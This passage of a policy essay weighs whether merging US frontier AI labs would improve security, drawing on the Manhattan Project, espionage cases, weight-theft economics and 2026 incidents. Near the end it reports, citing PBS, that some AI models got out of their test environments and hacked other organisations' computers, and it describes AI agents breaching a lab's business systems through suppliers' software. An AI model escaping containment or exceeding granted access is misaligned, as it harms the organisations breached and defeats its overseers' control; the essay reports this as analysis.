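Most of Apollo's centres survived even though NASA could say in 1973 that the programme had achieved its objectives. An AI project would have no comparable moment, because labs replace each model within months and people disagree about what would count as AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that the companies in the government project he proposed could turn to civilian products after the most dangerous period. But the people who knew most about whether that period was over would be those running the project, who would have the most to lose by saying so.

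A fixed end date would be easier to enforce than a goal. Federal payments to SEMATECH stopped after about ten years, in line with an unwritten understanding. That was easy for members who had large businesses of their own. A lab that existed only as a national project would have no such businesses to return to, unless the law that created it also set out how to divide it again.

Many people would already depend on the project when it began. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Meta had promised $279 billion in future data-centre rent by the middle of 2026, up from $183 billion a quarter earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that technology companies are turning to leases, joint ventures and loans tied to particular sites as their spending outgrows their own cash. Property funds, banks and private lenders therefore have money in buildings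 that have little use without an AI company to rent them.

He lists dependence on a few tenants among the risks to these investors. A merger would worsen this risk by turning several tenants into one. Now, if one lab fails, another can take over its data centres. Anthropic has already taken over Colossus 1 from xAI, although xAI had not failed. If the only large tenant got into trouble, its landlords and lenders would all have reason to ask the government to rescue it.

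The wider public also has a stake. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the build-out alone had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices doubled the estimate to about 0.6%. If those share gains disappeared, much of the growth could go too. The people who depended on Apollo lived mostly near its centres and contractors, and particular members and committees of Congress protected them. By contrast, anyone with a retirement fund may now own shares in the companies building for AI. Officials who wanted to stop a merged lab for safety reasons would have to consider the effect on the stock market.

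These pressures exist without a merger, and some features of AI make them easier to resist than the pressures on NASA. A lab can stop training stronger models and still sell the ones it has, so a pause need not idle its whole workforce or all its data centres, though its owner would still have to pay for any idle chips. Research and training together took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a pause in training alone would have idled less than that.

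Public ownership would remove a merged lab's private shareholders but not its landlords or staff. Livermore had no shareholders and kept growing through a moratorium on nuclear tests. The most useful protection from the earlier cases is a separate body that can say no to the programme and does not depend on it. The Defense Department could cancel Livermore's nuclear missile engine because it was the customer and did not need the engine. For a merged lab, such a body would need its own experts, but the lab would be the main employer of people with the right experience.

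### What allies could rely on

American allies would have to decide whether to trust promises of access. In 1946, Congress overrode the wartime agreements Roosevelt had signed with Britain, and uranium gave the British more bargaining power than those agreements did. Today's allies control several things that AI developers need. According to Dean, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the relevant chip manufacturing, and South Korea's SK Hynix makes about 60% of the fast memory that AI chips require. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies most of the advanced machines for chip factories.

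This is a stronger position than Britain had, at least on paper, but it is harder to use. An enrichment plant needs a constant supply of uranium, while chips already in an American data centre keep working if deliveries stop. The countries would also have to act together, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Their leverage would work slowly, by preventing the merged lab from growing, and it would be greatest before they agreed to join.

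Allies could also ask for data centres on their own territory. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that about 30% of the big cloud companies' capital spending already takes place outside the United States. A host government could seize the building in a dispute, but any model running there would soon be out of date.

For now, allied governments and companies can buy from several competing labs, so they still have options if one refuses them. Joining an American merger would trade this choice for a promise. If the promise failed, they could try to build their own lab, as Britain built its own bomb with scientists who had worked on the American one. Researchers returning from a merged lab would also bring back useful knowledge, but their governments would still need about $41 billion for each one-gigawatt campus.

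## Where the cases fail as guides to security

A foreign researcher who returned home from a merged American lab could take much of its knowledge, and so could a spy. A thief could use what an AI lab holds much sooner than the Soviet Union could use what its spies took from Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project, with its guarded sites and code names, is therefore a limited guide for the many people who have it in mind when they want to merge the labs for security.

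### What a thief would get

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but the first Soviet test came more than four years later. Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build an industry to turn it into plutonium, and their first production reactor started up in June 1948. The Manhattan Project also spent far more on producing material than on designing the bomb, with only 4% of its spending going to Los Alamos.

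Stolen model weights are much closer to a finished weapon. The thief needs enough suitable chips to run the model but doesn't have to repeat the training. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) warn that the theft would immediately erase the victim's lead in basic training. The thief might even come out ahead, because it would have its own discoveries as well as the stolen ones, and an unspent research budget. They think Russia, which lacks the chips and staff to train a frontier model, may have enough equipment to run one.

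The number of chips still matters after a theft. Recent models give better answers when they compute for longer, so a country with more chips can get more out of the same weights. A stolen model also goes out of date within months, and the thief then has to steal the next one.

Research ideas are even easier to take than weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea can make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. Soviet scientists learned from spies that a reactor could make plutonium, but they still had to build the reactor, whereas a lab that already has chips can start testing an idea almost immediately.

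Rivals also find the same methods independently. The Chinese company DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, made its training more than ten times as efficient. They mention this to show what American labs stand to lose, but it also shows that a Chinese lab can make such discoveries without spies. A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. A lab can close suspicious accounts, but as long as it sells answers to the public, some will reach imitators.

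AI is making discoveries harder to keep secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure period for serious software flaws from 90 days to 30. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to AI making it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Training methods differ from software flaws, but AI systems that help with research should make both easier to rediscover.

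A one-gigawatt data centre can't be hidden. Commercial satellite images clearly show the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment, so a rival can estimate how much compute it holds and knows where to attack. Oak Ridge was built before there were satellites to photograph it. The same visibility would help if governments agreed to limit training, because each could watch for new construction by the other.

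### A lead of months

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the American test. In August 2026 Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source models only a few months behind the leading American models. If the gap is six months, the American lead in AI is about an eighth as long as its lead with the bomb. The labs' unreleased models are probably further ahead, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

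A short lead limits what better security can achieve. Stealing a lab's model saves a rival roughly the time it would need to match the model by its own work, so even perfect security preserves a lead of only that length. For the bomb, that time was perhaps five or six years, and espionage shortened it by one or two. For AI, it may well be longer than six months, because earlier thefts may already have narrowed the gap. But if it is less than a year, a merged lab could not pause for a year without losing its lead, however well it guarded its secrets.

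### Is China already inside?

Harris and Harris write that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents in them or access to their systems. They spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. Most of their evidence comes from these interviews, and they name hardly anyone they quote.

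A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence told the Harrises that China had severely penetrated all the labs. A researcher said the running joke at their lab was that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. A former OpenAI researcher knew of two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them unnoticed. He said managers had left both open for months. His account shows that a theft was possible, but not that one happened. Insiders in the Harrises' earlier research said that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, but the 2025 study gives no details that would let a reader check this.

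The public cases are firmer evidence, but they cover less. A grand jury indicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Chinese hackers also sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, and others obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' data. China evidently wants American technology and sometimes gets it, but none of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

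Harris and Harris advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every American lab's research secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies. If so, it is a little surprising that Chinese models still trail. A shortage of chips could explain the gap, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called American export controls the main obstacle to Chinese progress. Chinese intelligence might also keep a stolen model for its own use rather than share it. It is reasonable to believe that China has some spies in the labs, but the evidence does not establish that it gets all their secrets.

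### What tighter security would cost

The study recommends treating the labs much like weapons laboratories. Investigators would check researchers' travel history and where their relatives live, and would keep monitoring their communications after they were hired. Staff would hand over their personal phones and laptops for review. The most sensitive research would move to new sites far from cities, where eavesdroppers have fewer places to hide.

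Several experts told Harris and Harris that the highest level of security would almost certainly require new data centres too. That level, the top of a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. One expert thought that even the second-highest level would take at least 18 months to two years to reach.

Harris and Harris accept that such measures slow research, and that falling behind China because of too much security would be as bad as losing secrets to China. The effect on staff could be severe. A senior researcher at one lab told them that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many are Chinese citizens. China puts pressure on people through their relatives, so a loyal researcher with parents in Shanghai might fail the vetting. They propose faster clearances, a bigger version of the programme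 that lets American national laboratories hire foreigners, and an executive order that would allow labs to dismiss people because of their background checks.

Dismissed researchers may take their skills to the rival. In 1950 American officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. A ban on foreigners at Los Alamos would have kept out the spy Klaus Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller. It would not have kept out the laboratory's three other known spies, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, who were all born in the United States.

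Strict secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes or misconduct. Harris and Harris want researchers to be able to warn the government directly, because some labs carefully filter what officials hear. But researchers may hesitate to report their managers if the project is reading their messages.

### Fewer places to defend

A merged lab would probably have a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer points where an intruder could try to get in, because it would have one set of security systems instead of five and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could also spend more on security than any single lab does now, and would probably get the government's best protection.

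Suppose that each of five labs has a 10% chance of losing its best weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses them is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If a thief would be satisfied with any of the five models, and each separate lab has a 10% risk of theft, a merged lab with the same 10% risk is about four times safer than the five together. But if common standards cut each separate lab's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or just under 10%, about the same as for the merged lab.

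Merging may not make research secrets any safer. If each of the five labs holds a different fifth of the secrets, a thief who breaks into one lab takes a fifth of them, while a thief who breaks into the merged lab may take them all. If every lab, including the merged one, has a 10% chance of being broken into, the expected loss is a tenth of the secrets either way. The merged lab could reduce the expected loss by keeping its teams apart, but it would then lose some of the benefit of pooling their knowledge.

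The risks are not really independent, because the labs rely on much of the same equipment and open-source software. For example, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor servers, and these chips have privileged access to the machines they monitor. A flaw in them could expose all five labs at once, and would expose a merged lab just as badly.

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, accept that merging would improve security if nothing else changed, but they expect a single project to be a more valuable target, which foreign states would attack harder and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. Some of the attack surface, such as the number of people and buildings, depends on total size rather than on the number of labs, so a national project that employed more people than the five labs together could be easier to get into.

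Hadshar and Davidson also argue that the government could protect several labs itself or set very high security standards, which companies would have a strong motive to meet if they could not sell AI otherwise. They guess that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the most skill and would have even more reason to try.

Sabotage is another reason to avoid putting everything in one place. Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Protecting it would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. A merged lab could also protect itself by spreading its chips over several sites, but five labs with their own data centres already have some of that protection.

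### The incidents of 2026

On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company put a camera in the room and that, according to the FBI, the footage showed an OpenAI engineer checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested the engineer, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI saw no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, and the criminal complaint gives no reason for the recordings.

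If the accusation is true, the recordings targeted conversations, which can be enough to give away a valuable idea. Merging OpenAI with other labs would not have prevented this, since a merged lab also needs meeting rooms and engineers. A merger might have made the recordings more valuable, because they could have captured several labs' secrets.

Later in October the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that they got in through sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. An unnamed Trump administration official said China might not be far behind, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says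 Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

Anthropic confirms a limited intrusion but says its weights, source code and customers' conversations stayed safe. It also says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part. On this account, Anthropic guarded its weights better than its internal discussions. A merged lab would have fewer suppliers to check than five labs, but a common security standard for suppliers would help just as much.

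The clearest test of secrecy came in December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and have a small team do any further work in coordination with the agency. The two labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. Anthropic's *Security* page also lists a joint statement of 2 December on the move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to resist quantum computers.

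Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The short American lead supports this view. Rivals now know there are weaknesses to find, much as governments knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Within months, those rivals may have models able to find the weaknesses. A few months of secrecy still helps, because it gives banks and governments time to start replacing weak codes. The two labs restricted the findings without merging, just as Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his graphite result before the Manhattan Project existed.

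AI models have also created a hazard absent from the older cases. In 2026, some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

### Which gains need a merger

Much of what Harris and Harris recommend would work with separate labs. They want the government to send all the labs regular warnings about foreign spying, and the NSA to help each lab find and fix its security weaknesses.

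| Security gain | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Warnings and test attacks by government experts | An agreement with each lab |
| Better vetting of staff | Common rules and a faster clearance system |
| Safer chips, software and business suppliers | Common standards, perhaps with joint purchasing |
| Fewer answers for imitators to train on | Limits on sales, whether or not the labs merge |
| Fewer sets of frontier weights to guard | A merger, or a limit on how many labs may train such models |
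| Fewer secrets passing between American rivals when staff change jobs | A merger, or strict limits on changing jobs |

Common standards have to be compulsory. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders neglected security because improving it would set them back in the race and the government would punish bad security only lightly. A lab that spends a year on better protection can lose customers to one that does not. If every American lab has to meet the same standard, none loses ground to the others, though all may lose ground to China.

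The best security argument for a merger is that few people can defend a lab against a determined state. A former intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that he knew of no highly secure project on the scale that AI would need. If the government can protect only one such project, four of five separate labs would be left exposed. But the labs might be able to share the protection without merging. Anthropic already rents a data centre from SpaceX, which owns a competing lab. Several labs could similarly rent separate halls in the same hardened sites, with government specialists guarding all of them.
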